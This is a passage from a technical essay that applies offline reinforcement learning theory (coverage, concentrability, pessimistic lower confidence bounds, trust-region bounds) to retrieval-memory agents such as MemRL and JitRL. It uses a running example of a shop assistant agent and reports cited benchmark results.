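When repetition isn't possible, random exposure is the main alternative. Suppose the shop agent shows a particular record in a random 10% of 1,000 tasks, which gives about 100 observations. If the agent succeeds about half the time, its success rate with the record has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100} = 0.05$, about four times as precise as MemRL's running utility ever becomes. The difference between this rate and the rate on the other 900 tasks has a standard error of only 0.053. A test of this size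 would usually detect an effect of 20 percentage points but would often miss one of 5.

The agent can't test every record with many random exposures. If it writes one record per task and reserves one place per prompt for a randomly chosen record, each record gets one exposure on average, however long the agent runs. If it gives 100 exposures to each record it tests, it can test at most 1% of its records. When Behnam and Wang spread their exposures over a full store of 487 records, 64% of the records got none. Their successful experiment used a pool chosen with knowledge of which records the answers needed. The practical selection rules they tried found almost none of those records.

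Spreading exposure evenly may also waste retrievals on records that a new retrieval policy is unlikely to use. In an example in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, the target policy chose among the ten best actions, and uniform logging often gave estimates near 0 or 1 in small samples. An agent would do better to favour records that the new policy is likely to use, while logging the probability of retrieving each one.

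The number of tasks lost to random retrieval depends on how good the agent already is. When Yang and colleagues paired memories with random questions, the added memory corrected 11.8% of the answers that were wrong without it and made wrong 14.5% of those that were right. At those rates, on tasks with a random memory, the success rate would fall by about 1.4 percentage points for an agent that normally succeeds 50% of the time and by about 9 points for one that succeeds 80% of the time. Behnam and Wang saw a similar pattern. Random exposure lowered their average answer score from 0.223 to 0.197, though the difference could be due to chance, and the loss came mainly from two questions that ordinary retrieval already handled well.

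Filling the prompt's whole memory section with randomly chosen memories can make a model perform much worse than giving it none. In Liang and colleagues' tests on WebShop, a simulated shop, Qwen3-8B succeeded in 41.6% of tasks without memories and 29.8% with random ones, although the smaller Qwen3-4B did slightly better with random memories than without.

If an agent loses nine successes during a test and finds a record that raises its success rate by 10 points, it makes up the loss after using that record 90 times. If only one tested record in ten is that good, it needs 900 uses. Testing may be worthwhile for an agent that handles order totals all day, but an agent whose tasks rarely repeat would probably never make up the loss.

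## What happens on tasks unlike those in memory?

When someone first asks the shop agent to cancel a subscription, its memory holds no attempt at that task, so importance weighting has nothing to reweight. Offline reinforcement learning measures how serious such gaps are with the *concentrability coefficient*,

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)},$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the share of its steps that the target policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $d^{D}(s,a)$ is the share of such steps in the data. (With discounting, later steps count for less.) If opening the refund form makes up 10% of the target policy's steps but only 0.5% of the data, the ratio for that action is 20. The coefficient is 1 when the data come from the target policy itself, and infinite when the policy does something the data never show.

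The coefficient can be far smaller than the product of ratios in an importance weight. In the earlier example with two equally likely actions at each of 20 steps, the product was about a million. If every step starts from the same state, the coefficient is 2, because half of the recorded steps contain the action the target policy takes. Jiang and Xie use a similar example to show how much a learner gains from recognising that different histories lead to the same state.

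### How much data good coverage saves

Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved how the need for data grows with this coefficient. For rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with high probability, from about

$$N \approx \frac{S\,C^{*}}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

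recorded steps. Here $S$ is the number of states and $C^{*}$ is the coefficient for the optimal policy. They also prove that no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer in the worst case. Both results leave out constant and logarithmic factors, and the constant that their proof shows to be sufficient is about three million. The formula is therefore useful for seeing how the requirement scales, and much less so for deciding how many records to collect. Even without the constant, 1,000 states, $C^{*} = 20$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 give 20 million steps.

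The theorem assumes independent samples, known rewards and a finite list of states. A text agent rarely encounters exactly the same state twice. Strictly speaking, any newly worded request makes the coefficient infinite, because the instruction is part of the state.

Encouragingly, the theorem requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. Many earlier results required *all-policy coverage*, in which the coefficient stays small for every policy the learner might choose. An algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimate may pick one that looks good because of a few lucky records, so all the estimates have to be accurate. Sometimes no dataset can provide all-policy coverage. Jiang and Xie describe a tree with $A$ branches at each of $H$ steps, where the coefficient for some policy is at least $A^H$ whatever the data, which is over a million for four branches and ten steps.

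Algorithms that rank policies by lower confidence bounds need only *single-policy coverage*. Jiang and Xie's theorem for such an algorithm lets us compare its result with any policy that the data cover well, even if the optimal policy isn't one of them. If the shop agent's memory covers the search box and the Orders menu but never the sales report, the theorem can guarantee a result close to the best use of the box and the menu, but not one that matches a policy that runs the report.

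### When coverage isn't enough

Good coverage doesn't guarantee that an algorithm finds the right values. Consider the two states from the discussion of bootstrapping, with estimated values $w$ and $2w$, no rewards, and $\gamma = 0.95$. The episode ends after the second state. Suppose 90% of the data come from the first state and 10% from the second. The target policy visits the two about equally often, so the coefficient is only about 5.

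In each round, the algorithm fits a new $w'$ as closely as possible to the targets, which are $1.9w$ for the first state and 0 for the second. It minimises

$$0.9\,(w' - 1.9w)^2 + 0.1\,(2w')^2,$$

and the answer is $w' \approx 1.32w$. After ten rounds the estimate is about 15 times as far from the truth as at the start. This happens with unlimited data, perfect fitting and a correct answer, $w = 0$, that the algorithm could represent.

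Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 result of this kind and identify the missing condition as *Bellman completeness*. This condition requires the set of functions the algorithm can represent to contain the true values and the result of updating any function in the set. Here the update gives target values of $1.9w$ and 0, which a single parameter can match only if $w$ is zero. A more flexible set doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it contains more functions whose updates must also be in the set.

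A different limit applies to every learner, even when the data come from an optimal expert and the coefficient is exactly 1. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) prove that for any learner there is an environment in which its expected shortfall is at least of order $SH/N$. Here $S$ is the number of states, $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective number of steps, and returns are at most 1. With 1,000 states, $H = 10$ and 100,000 recorded steps, the bound is 0.1, again up to a constant. The shortfall comes from states that happen to be missing from the data, where the learner has no basis for choosing an action.

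These results are less of an obstacle for a policy that stays close to the data. Suppose the target policy never makes an action more than 1.05 times as likely as the behaviour policy does. Over 20 steps, the factor $C^H$ in the importance-weighting bound is only 2.7, so an analyst can estimate the policy's value accurately without fitting a value function. But such a policy has little room to improve. The shop agent could raise its use of the search box from 25% to at most 26.25%, which would raise its success rate from 50% to 50.5%.

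### Averaging over similar records

When a state is missing from memory, a retrieval agent uses similar states as evidence about it. Off-policy theory can also allow for missing states. Jiang and Xie show that if values are a weighted sum of features, the data only need to cover the combinations of features that the target policy encounters, so coverage can be adequate even for states that never appear in the data. Nearest-neighbour retrieval relies on a simpler assumption, that similar states have similar values.

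JitRL's error bound, without its policy-drift term, shows how this assumption limits the error. Suppose values change by at most $L = 0.5$ per unit of distance, the neighbours are $d = 0.2$ away on average, and each of $k = 10$ returns has noise of $\sigma = 0.5$. The bias is then at most $L\,d = 0.10$, and the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, about 0.16.

These estimates are good enough for some decisions. The search box leads to success 80% of the time and the menu 40%. If the biases push the two estimates towards each other, the expected gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. With a standard error of 0.22 on the difference, the agent would still rank the actions correctly about 81% of the time.

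At a distance of 0.4, the biases could cancel the gap. More records at the same distance would reduce the noise but wouldn't restore the guarantee. The scores alone don't show this bias, because ten neighbours can agree with each other as closely at a distance of 0.8 as at 0.2. An agent that bases its confidence only on the number and spread of the scores will be overconfident on unfamiliar tasks.

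### Why similar text can have different values

The calculation depends on $L$, which may have no useful value for text. Suppose the shop's order list can show either all orders or only completed ones. The two pages have nearly the same text, and the encoder places them 0.02 apart. Reading the top row gives the right total 90% of the time on the first page and 10% on the second. To cover this pair, $L$ must be at least $0.8/0.02 = 40$. At a distance of 0.2, the bound on the bias is then 8, which is too large to be useful for a quantity between 0 and 1.

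Task descriptions can leave out details that affect which action is best. When Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues retrieved episodes by task description alone, several often had the same similarity score. In ALFWorld, the same instruction can apply to rooms with the objects in different places, so two tasks can have zero distance between them but different best first actions.

They also tried searching the memory again at every step, using the history of the episode so far. For Ministral 3-8B, a frozen 8-billion-parameter model, this raised success on one group of tasks from 62.8% to 65.6% when the memory held only records of those kinds of tasks. When the memory also held other kinds, it lowered success from 65.0% to 55.7%. They suggest that replacing the examples at each step removes the ones that explained the agent's earlier actions.

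Zhang and colleagues also use smoothness in MemRL's theory, but only to say that scores within a group of similar tasks have limited variance. Any score between −1 and 1 has limited variance, however different the tasks are. An agent needs the *average* score when using a given record to be similar across those tasks, and the argument doesn't establish this.

A designer can fix some cases by storing details such as the filter setting in separate fields and requiring an exact match on them. This works only for details someone knows are important, though comparing the scores of very similar records may reveal others.

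### Falling back on the bare model

MemRL ignores records below a similarity threshold and uses the frozen model alone if none remain. The agent therefore departs from the frozen model's behaviour only where it has evidence from similar tasks. The threshold is a version of what offline reinforcement learning calls a *support constraint*, a rule that keeps a policy to choices the data support.

For an agent that searches once per task, this gives a simple guarantee. Let $q$ be the share of tasks for which no record passes the threshold. The overall success rate is

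$$(1-q)\,p_{\text{memory}} + q\,p_{\text{bare}},$$

where $p_{\text{memory}}$ is the success rate on the tasks with a retrieved record and $p_{\text{bare}}$ is the bare model's on the rest. The memory can't affect the tasks in the second group, however bad its records are. An engineer can estimate $p_{\text{bare}}$ by running the model on a sample of those tasks, with the ordinary Hoeffding margin and no assumption about coverage. The sample should come from the uncovered tasks themselves, because unusual requests may also be harder.

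Offline theory has no equivalent of $p_{\text{bare}}$. In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the learner chooses uniformly at random in states missing from the data. Random choices would rarely complete a household task with many steps. A pretrained model has learned from text about kitchens and refund forms, so its success rate on an unrecorded task can be much higher, and it varies by model. On ALFWorld without memory, Zhang and colleagues measured success rates of 27.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 77.7% for GPT-5-mini. The worst-case theorem still holds for environments where nothing learned elsewhere is relevant, but in most shops some of what the model learned elsewhere is relevant.

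The protection also depends on where the threshold lies. The calculation with the search box and the menu suggests a distance of 0.4, where the two biases could cancel the gap. MemRL instead sets the threshold so that a fifth of all pairs of tasks in a benchmark pass it. This gives a cosine similarity of 0.62 for ALFWorld but only 0.25 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The average question there has about 500 others above the threshold, most of which have little to do with it. Once the memory is full, the agent will probably almost never fall back on the bare model.

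The experiments don't isolate the threshold's effect. When Zhang and colleagues removed both the threshold and the rescaling of similarity and utility, the share of the agent's exam failures that were on previously solved questions rose from 4.1% to 7.3%, but either change could be responsible. When they merged the memories from operating-system and database tasks in another test, success fell from 78.8% to 78.4% on operating-system tasks and stayed at 96.0% on database tasks. They credit the similarity filter, but taking the ten most similar records would probably have excluded most of the irrelevant ones even without a threshold.

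### Do records from other tasks help?

Zhang and colleagues compared the full version of MemRL with one that could use feedback only from earlier attempts at the same task. The table shows the share of tasks each version solved at least once in ten passes, and the share solved at least once in ten independent attempts without memory.

| Benchmark | Average similarity between tasks | No memory | Same task only | All tasks |
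|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.518 | 92.8% | 93.0% | 98.1% |
| Operating systems | 0.390 | 75.6% | 71.4% | 80.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.186 | 52.4% | 61.0% | 60.6% |

Records from other tasks added 5.1 points in ALFWorld and 9.0 on operating systems, where tasks resemble each other, but they added nothing on the exam. Feedback on the same task added 8.6 points on the exam and nothing in ALFWorld.

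This fits the idea that records help only on similar tasks, but three benchmarks can't establish it. They used different models, and the exam questions are the only tasks that the agent answers in a single step. Results on new tasks are more mixed. On programming problems, MemRL's memory added 11.0 points when the agent repeated the tasks but only 2.3 on new ones. On database tasks, it added about 10 points in both cases. Yet the two benchmarks have almost the same similarity threshold (0.38 and 0.37), so general similarity is evidently a poor guide to whether a record will transfer. Records may transfer better between database tasks because those tasks keep needing the same few operations.

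### Withholding the right kind of record

Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues tested coverage more directly by controlling which kinds of task were in memory. They divided ALFWorld's six kinds of task into an easy group (moving an object, cleaning it before putting it away, and examining it under a lamp) and a hard group (heating an object, cooling one, and moving two objects). A scripted expert supplied the records, and the frozen Ministral model received four at a time.

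When the records came from the same group as the task, the model succeeded on 63.0% of easy tasks and 62.8% of hard ones. Records from hard tasks raised success on easy tasks from 8.2% without memory to 40.2%, but records from easy tasks raised success on hard tasks only from 0% to 7.1%.

Concentrability may explain this asymmetry. Heating a potato and putting it on the table also requires finding it, picking it up and putting it down, so the records of hard tasks cover much of what the easy tasks require, but none of the records of easy tasks include heating an object. The prompt listed the available types of action, so the model had the command for heating, but it could rarely work out the whole procedure from an example of cleaning.

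Another experiment varied both the number and kind of records, with two in the prompt at a time. It also included a version of the model fine-tuned on easy tasks with retrieved records in the prompt. All figures are success rates on hard tasks.

| Memory | Frozen model | Model trained to use records |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.0% | 30.6% |
| 1,748 easy-task records | 8.7% | 41.5% |
| 15 hard-task records | 36.1% | 83.6% |
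| 1,805 hard-task records | 44.3% | 91.8% |
| Failed attempts at the same tasks | 0.0% | 60.7% |

Fifteen records of the right kinds were far more useful than 1,748 of the wrong kinds. Record quality doesn't explain the difference, because 97.5% of the easy-task episodes were successful, compared with 62.2% of the full hard-task set. Training the model to use its memory helped in every row, but it didn't make up for missing coverage. With only easy-task records, the trained model still did worse than the frozen model with four records of the right kinds.

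There were only 61 hard test tasks, and an 8-billion-parameter model is small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might easily adapt an example of cleaning to a task that involves heating. The size of the gap may therefore be different for current agents, though the test would be easy to repeat with one.

The last row is the closest to self-improvement, because an agent facing an unfamiliar kind of task has no expert and must start with its own attempts. The frozen model had failed every hard task, and seeing those failures didn't help it solve any. Seeing failures helped the trained model greatly in ALFWorld but made it worse in ScienceWorld, the text-based science tasks. A frozen agent that sometimes succeeds without memory is more likely to improve, because its first few successes can supply the coverage its memory lacks.

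## Is retrieving the highest-scoring episodes cautious?

Reusing only the highest-scoring episodes is closer to optimism than to caution. Each of those episodes has worked at least once, but the highest scores in a noisy set are partly due to luck. Offline reinforcement learning has a cautious rule, called *pessimism*, that ranks options by a lower confidence bound on their value, so an option with little evidence ranks low even if its few scores are perfect.

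### Lucky records

Suppose the shop agent has 50 records that each lead to success half the time, and it has tried each one four times. A given record succeeds all four times with probability $0.5^4 = 1/16$, so the probability that at least one record has a perfect score is

$$1 - (15/16)^{50} \approx 0.96.$$

Suppose the memory also holds a record with a true success rate of 80%, which has succeeded in 34 of 40 attempts. An agent that ranks records by average score will nearly always pick a record with four successes in four attempts instead. It will then succeed in 50% of tasks rather than 80%.

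A record's average is unbiased if the record is chosen without looking at the scores. Choosing the record with the highest average introduces an error, because the choice and the estimation errors depend on the same data. The chosen record therefore tends to be one with a large error in its favour. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this *spurious correlation*.

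A growing memory makes this worse. With 10 such records, the chance that at least one has a perfect score is 48%, and every new task adds another record that the agent has hardly tested. A similarity filter helps by reducing the number of candidates. With five of these records, the chance falls to 28%.

### Counting thin evidence against a record

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple lower bound. If a record has an average score of $\bar x$ over $n$ independent attempts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true value is at least

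$$\bar x - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the lower bound is 0.39 for four successes out of four and 0.66 for 34 out of 40, so the agent now prefers the second, better record.

Jiang and Xie give a short proof of what this rule guarantees. Let $Q(m)$ be the true value of option $m$, $L(m)$ its lower bound, and $\hat m$ the option with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds are correct, then for any option $m$

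$$Q(m) - Q(\hat m) \;\le\; Q(m) - L(\hat m) \;\le\; Q(m) - L(m).$$

The first step holds because $L(\hat m)$ is no higher than $Q(\hat m)$, and the second because $\hat m$ has the highest bound. The right-hand side depends only on $m$, so compared with any option $m$, the agent loses at most the amount by which the bound underestimates $m$.

For an agent that ranks by the averages $\hat Q$, the same reasoning gives

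$$Q(m) - Q(\hat m) \;\le\; \big[Q(m) - \hat Q(m)\big] + \big[\hat Q(\hat m) - Q(\hat m)\big].$$

The last bracket is the overestimate of the highest-scoring option. This could be the largest error anywhere in the memory, so good evidence about the best record doesn't protect the agent from it.

The proof applies only if all 51 bounds in the example hold at once. Dividing $\delta$ by 51 ensures this, and lowers the bounds to 0.07 and 0.56. The ranking stays the same, and the agent's loss compared with the 80% record is at most 0.24. For the agent that ranks by averages, the possible error on a single record with four attempts is 0.93, almost the whole scale.

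Jin and colleagues extend the result to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from each estimated value. If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \;\le\; 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation is taken over the states that the optimal policy $\pi^*$ visits, so uncertainty about other states doesn't affect the bound. The theorem requires no minimum coverage, but the bound is weak if the data miss part of the optimal path. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the numbers of features and steps.

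The penalties add up over a long task. The web tasks in JitRL's tests took about six steps on average. If the penalty is 0.05 at every step, the bound allows a loss of 0.6, which is large when success scores 1. An agent that chooses its records once per task incurs only one penalty.

The penalty is also harder to calculate when a task has many steps. Jiang and Xie describe an algorithm that evaluates the current policy using whichever value function consistent with the data gives it the lowest value. It then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of that pessimistic value. JitRL uses nearly the same formula with an ordinary average, so a designer could make its correction more cautious by changing only the estimate. The guarantee wouldn't follow automatically, because Jiang and Xie's algorithm updates its own previous policy in each round, while JitRL always starts from the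 frozen model.

### Good results from bad bets

Suppose the shop agent can answer a question about a customer's latest order in two ways. It can read the top row of an unsorted list, which scores 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Or it can send the staff the whole list, which always scores 0.6. After 500 attempts of each kind, the agent will have about 150 scores of 1, all from reading the top row. If its memory keeps only scores above 0.9, it will contain only these lucky guesses. An agent that copies them will average 0.3, instead of the 0.6 it would get by sending the whole list.

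More data wouldn't correct this, and neither would a lower confidence bound computed only from the remaining episodes. If an action with a true value of 0.3 has 150 successes in its 150 remaining episodes, the bound is 0.90. Like importance weighting, the bound needs the scores of the discarded episodes too.

The same problem appears in *return-conditioned learning*, where a model learns to predict the action from the state and the return that followed. At test time, the user asks for a high return and the agent takes the predicted action. The Decision Transformer of 2021 is the best-known example. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows how this fails in a small gambling problem. One action always gives a reward of 1, the best average available, and two others give random rewards. When the user asks for a return of 1, the model picks a gamble a third of the time, even with unlimited data,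 because one of the gambles sometimes gives 1 as well.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that return-conditioned learning finds the optimal policy only under strong conditions: the environment is nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return corresponds to a single best action. Even on a website that always responds the same way, an agent can succeed by luck because the frozen model samples its actions at random.

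Copying successful episodes is safer when every score is 0 or 1. A filter keeps each action in proportion to its chance of passing the threshold. With pass-or-fail scores, that chance is the action's value, so copying the successes gives

$$\pi'(a|s) = \pi(a|s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

The average advantage of the new policy is then the variance of $Q$ across the old policy's actions, divided by $V$. This is never negative, so the condition of the policy improvement theorem holds, even in a random environment. In the earlier example with the search box and the menu, the variance is 0.03 and $V$ is 0.5, which gives 0.06, the rise from 50% to 56%. The result assumes that the episodes come from one policy and that there are enough of them to show the true proportions. With graded scores and a high threshold, the filter instead favours whichever action has the best chance of an exceptional result.

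Filtering whole episodes also discards good steps that came before a mistake. According to the economics survey, methods based on the Bellman equation can combine the good parts of different episodes if those episodes pass through the same state. In the shop, an agent might take the quickest route to a customer's profile and then read the wrong row, and a memory that keeps only successes would lose that route along with the rest of the failed attempt.

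### How current agents treat thin evidence

JitRL and MemRL both rank by estimates that don't explicitly account for uncertainty. Other designs account for it, but often to encourage exploration.

| Rule | Option with few attempts | Option with no attempts |
|---|---|---|
| JitRL | Plain average of the returns | The state's average plus a bonus, or zero |
| MemRL | Running utility, still close to its starting value of zero | Zero |
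| Sampling from a belief | A random draw with a wide spread | A draw from the initial belief |
| Upper confidence bound | Average plus a large bonus | Highest priority |
| Lower confidence bound | Average minus a large penalty | Lowest priority |

In JitRL, an action with a single return of 3 ranks above an action with nine returns that average 2. If the standard deviation of a return is 2, subtracting one standard error from each average would give 1.0 and 1.33, which reverses the ranking.

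Li and colleagues give untried actions an exploration bonus of $5/|N(s)|$, where $|N(s)|$ is the number of retrieved entries. The bonus is 0.5 with ten entries, but with only one it is 5, which is more than the highest possible return on web tasks. They apply the bonus with probability 0.65 in text games, where the agent plays each game 50 times, and 0.05 on websites.

Otherwise the untried action gets a value of zero, which Li and colleagues intend as a guard against too much exploration. This discourages exploration only where the average return is positive. If past actions in a state averaged −1, zero is above average, which favors the untried action. The agent therefore tends to repeat itself where it has done well and try something new where it has done badly. That seems reasonable, but it depends on where the evaluator puts zero on its scale.

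MemRL scores records by combining similarity and utility. Zhang and colleagues tested utility weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and equal weights worked best. With similarity alone, performance stopped improving early. As the utility weight approached 1, performance became volatile. Choosing records whose utility was high by chance would produce this kind of volatility. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the agent retrieved records that didn't fit the context, which is also plausible because a record can earn a high utility on other tasks. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

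MemRL is somewhat pessimistic by accident. If failures score 0, starting every utility at zero keeps the utilities of new records low at first, and four successes in a row raise a utility only to 0.76. But the utility doesn't show how many attempts it is based on. A record at 0.76 after four attempts looks the same as one that has stayed near 0.76 for a hundred. To compute a lower confidence bound, a designer would also have to store the number of attempts and the plain average.

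*Beyond Heuristics* (2025) proposes attaching an uncertainty measure to the estimated utility of every memory operation. This would be especially useful for deletion, since an agent may discover only later that it needed a deleted record. *Memory as Belief* (2026) keeps a probability distribution over each record's utility, draws a random value from each distribution, and retrieves the records with the highest values. A record that has rarely been tested has a wide distribution, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets tested again.

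These tests are useful only if the agent can tell which records contributed to the reward. *RoMeRL* (2026) reports an experiment with upper confidence bounds in which more exploration meant trying more records but lowered task performance. All the records in a prompt shared the same reward, so weakly relevant ones gained utility by appearing beside useful ones. A lower confidence bound wouldn't fix this, because repeated shared credit narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

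### When pessimism locks the agent in

The theorems about pessimism concern a learner that will never collect more data, but a deployed retrieval agent collects more with every task, which changes the argument considerably. Jin and colleagues point out that their penalty is the exploration bonus from online learning with its sign reversed. Steier describes the same contrast in terms of coverage, which is fixed by the dataset for an offline learner but which an online learner can increase by collecting data.

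Suppose the agent always retrieves the single record with the highest lower bound. The record with 34 successes in 40 attempts has a bound of 0.66. A new record would need 13 straight successes to beat this, but the agent never tries it. Even if the new record would always lead to success, the agent keeps using the old one and misses out on the higher success rate on every task.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that even offline learners can be too pessimistic. In their simplest example, the data contain only one of two options, and it succeeds half the time. An agent with a heavy penalty for uncertainty always chooses that option. Their Bayesian agent trains on many possible values for the unseen option, so it learns to try that option briefly at test time and then commit to the better of the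 two. Over 100 choices, it does slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the unseen option is worse, and much better when that option is good.

For a rough estimate of the benefit, suppose every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely for the unseen option. An agent that tries it ten times, and keeps it only if it succeeds at least six times, can expect about 60 successes in 100 tasks, compared with 50 for the pessimistic agent. The advantage depends on having many similar tasks left, and it would shrink if most new records were poor.

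Ni and colleagues also tested a full version of the method on 33 standard datasets, mostly from simulated control problems. Overall, it performed about as well as the leading conservative algorithms, and it got the best known result on seven datasets. It did best when the data were of low quality, or of medium quality with moderate coverage. This matters for a new retrieval agent, whose memory often consists of mediocre attempts. However, their agent was trained in a learned simulator to explore and adapt, and a frozen language model hasn't had that training.

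Their method still measures uncertainty, since it stops a simulated episode when the simulator becomes too unreliable. They object only to penalising uncertain actions. A retrieval agent could do something similar by choosing records by their lower bounds for most prompts and trying untested records in a small, logged share. If a mistake could issue a wrong refund, I would test those records in a copy of the shop and use only the lower bounds in the live one.

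### What a pessimistic retriever could guarantee

A designer can let the agent use the bare model by default and retrieve a record only if the record's lower bound is above the bare model's *upper* bound. If all the bounds hold, every choice is at least as good as using no memory. This guarantee applies to the tasks that the data represent, and it doesn't depend on how the frozen model reads its prompt.

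The rule can be very strict. Suppose the bare model has succeeded in 500 of 1,000 tasks, and we want 95% confidence that its upper bound and the lower bounds of all 51 records hold at once. Hoeffding's inequality gives the bare model an upper bound of 0.559 and the record with 34 successes in 40 attempts a lower bound of 0.555, so the record narrowly fails to qualify. An exact calculation for pass-or-fail scores raises the record's lower bound to about 0.61, and it would qualify. Designers should use the exact bound where they can.

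Adding records widens the bounds slowly. For a record with 40 attempts, the Hoeffding margin grows from 0.29 with 51 options to 0.39 with 10,000. But the options are whole ordered lists of records, so their number can grow much faster than the number of records.

Jin and colleagues' independence assumptions allow the policy that collects the data to change, even if another learning algorithm keeps improving it. They do require that, given the current state and action, the reward and next state don't depend on anything else in the past. A retriever that chooses once per task can meet this condition if the "state" is the task, the "action" is the exact list of records, and the model and environment stay fixed. JitRL's stored returns don't meet it, because they also depend on what an older policy did next.

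The simple Hoeffding bound assumes that the number of attempts is fixed in advance. It no longer applies if the number depends on the scores, as it does when the agent drops a record after an early failure. One remedy is a bound that holds for every possible number of attempts. Covering up to 1,000 attempts for each of 51 records lowers the bound for 34 successes in 40 attempts from 0.56 to 0.43.

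The attempts must also come from the kind of task on which the agent will use the record. Randomly assigning which attempts use the record keeps the comparison with the bare model fair. If the evidence comes from tasks that are only similar, the estimate needs to be lowered further to account for the difference.

A designer also cannot count 40 records as 40 independent pieces of evidence if the agent copied them from one another. The lower bounds allow for noise in the scores, but if the scorer consistently rewards the wrong answer, more attempts will raise that answer's lower bound.

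## Do limits on policy change hold when the update is a new record?

A lower confidence bound guards against a record that looks better than it is. Reinforcement learning also uses conservative updates, which limit how far the policy can move in one step, however good the evidence looks.

### Why a promising change can backfire

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, built their method on the *performance-difference lemma*, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces back to work by Howard in 1960. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

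$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The expectation is over the new policy's episodes, even though the advantages are those of the old policy. An analyst who has only old episodes knows how often the old policy visited each state. Using those frequencies in place of the new policy's gives an estimate of the gain, called the *surrogate*, which can have the wrong sign.

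Suppose the shop agent opens the Orders menu in 90% of episodes and succeeds in half of them. In the other 10%, it opens the customer's profile page, sorts the orders by date and succeeds 80% of the time. Its overall success rate is 53%. The agent then retrieves an episode in which it opened the profile page, read the top row without sorting and happened to be right. It copies both steps from then on, and its success rate falls to 30%.

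Opening the profile page has an advantage of $0.8 - 0.53 = +0.27$, and reading the top row has an advantage of $0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$. The old policy reached the profile page in a tenth of its episodes, so the surrogate predicts a gain of $0.27 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = +0.22$. The new policy reaches it in every episode, so the real change is $0.27 - 0.5 = -0.23$.

Kakade and Langford's remedy, *conservative policy iteration*, is to move only part of the way. At each step the agent follows the new policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise:

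$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a|s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a|s).$$

In the shop this gives a success rate of $0.53 + 0.22\alpha - 0.45\alpha^2$. The surrogate matches the initial slope, and its error grows with the square of $\alpha$. The success rate peaks at about 56% when $\alpha$ is 0.24 and drops below its starting value of 53% once $\alpha$ passes 0.49.

### How small is a safe step?

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any new policy. Their bound is

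$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2,$$

where $L_\pi$ is the old policy's value plus the surrogate gain, $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage, and $\alpha$ is now the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses this bound as its starting point for training language models.

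With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 10 and the penalty is $36\alpha^2$. The penalty is 0.09 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 9 for $\alpha = 0.5$. The surrogate gain can't exceed $2\alpha\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.1 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1 for $\alpha = 0.5$. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement of at most 0.01 at $\alpha = 0.05$, and it can't guarantee any at $\alpha = 0.5$. The largest possible gain equals the penalty at $\alpha = (1-\gamma)/(2\gamma)$, about 0.056 here, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement for any larger change, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

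Schulman and colleagues say that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. Their practical algorithm instead limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, and they set that limit by experiment.

The penalty grows with the length of the task. For tasks without discounting, *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound in which the number of steps $T$ replaces $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the classical penalty for a 4,096-token response in which no token's distribution moves by more than a KL divergence of 0.0001. The penalty is 1,677, while the reward is at most 1. The paper's sharper bounds reduce the penalty to 8.2, or 4.1 with extra information about the change, which is still too large to guarantee anything in that example.

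A web agent looks better if we count whole actions as steps. For a six-step task with a reward of at most 1, the classical penalty is $2T(T-1)\alpha^2 = 60\alpha^2$, which is 0.15 for $\alpha = 0.05$. For $\alpha = 0.5$ it is 15, which exceeds the maximum reward.

### One record can be a large step

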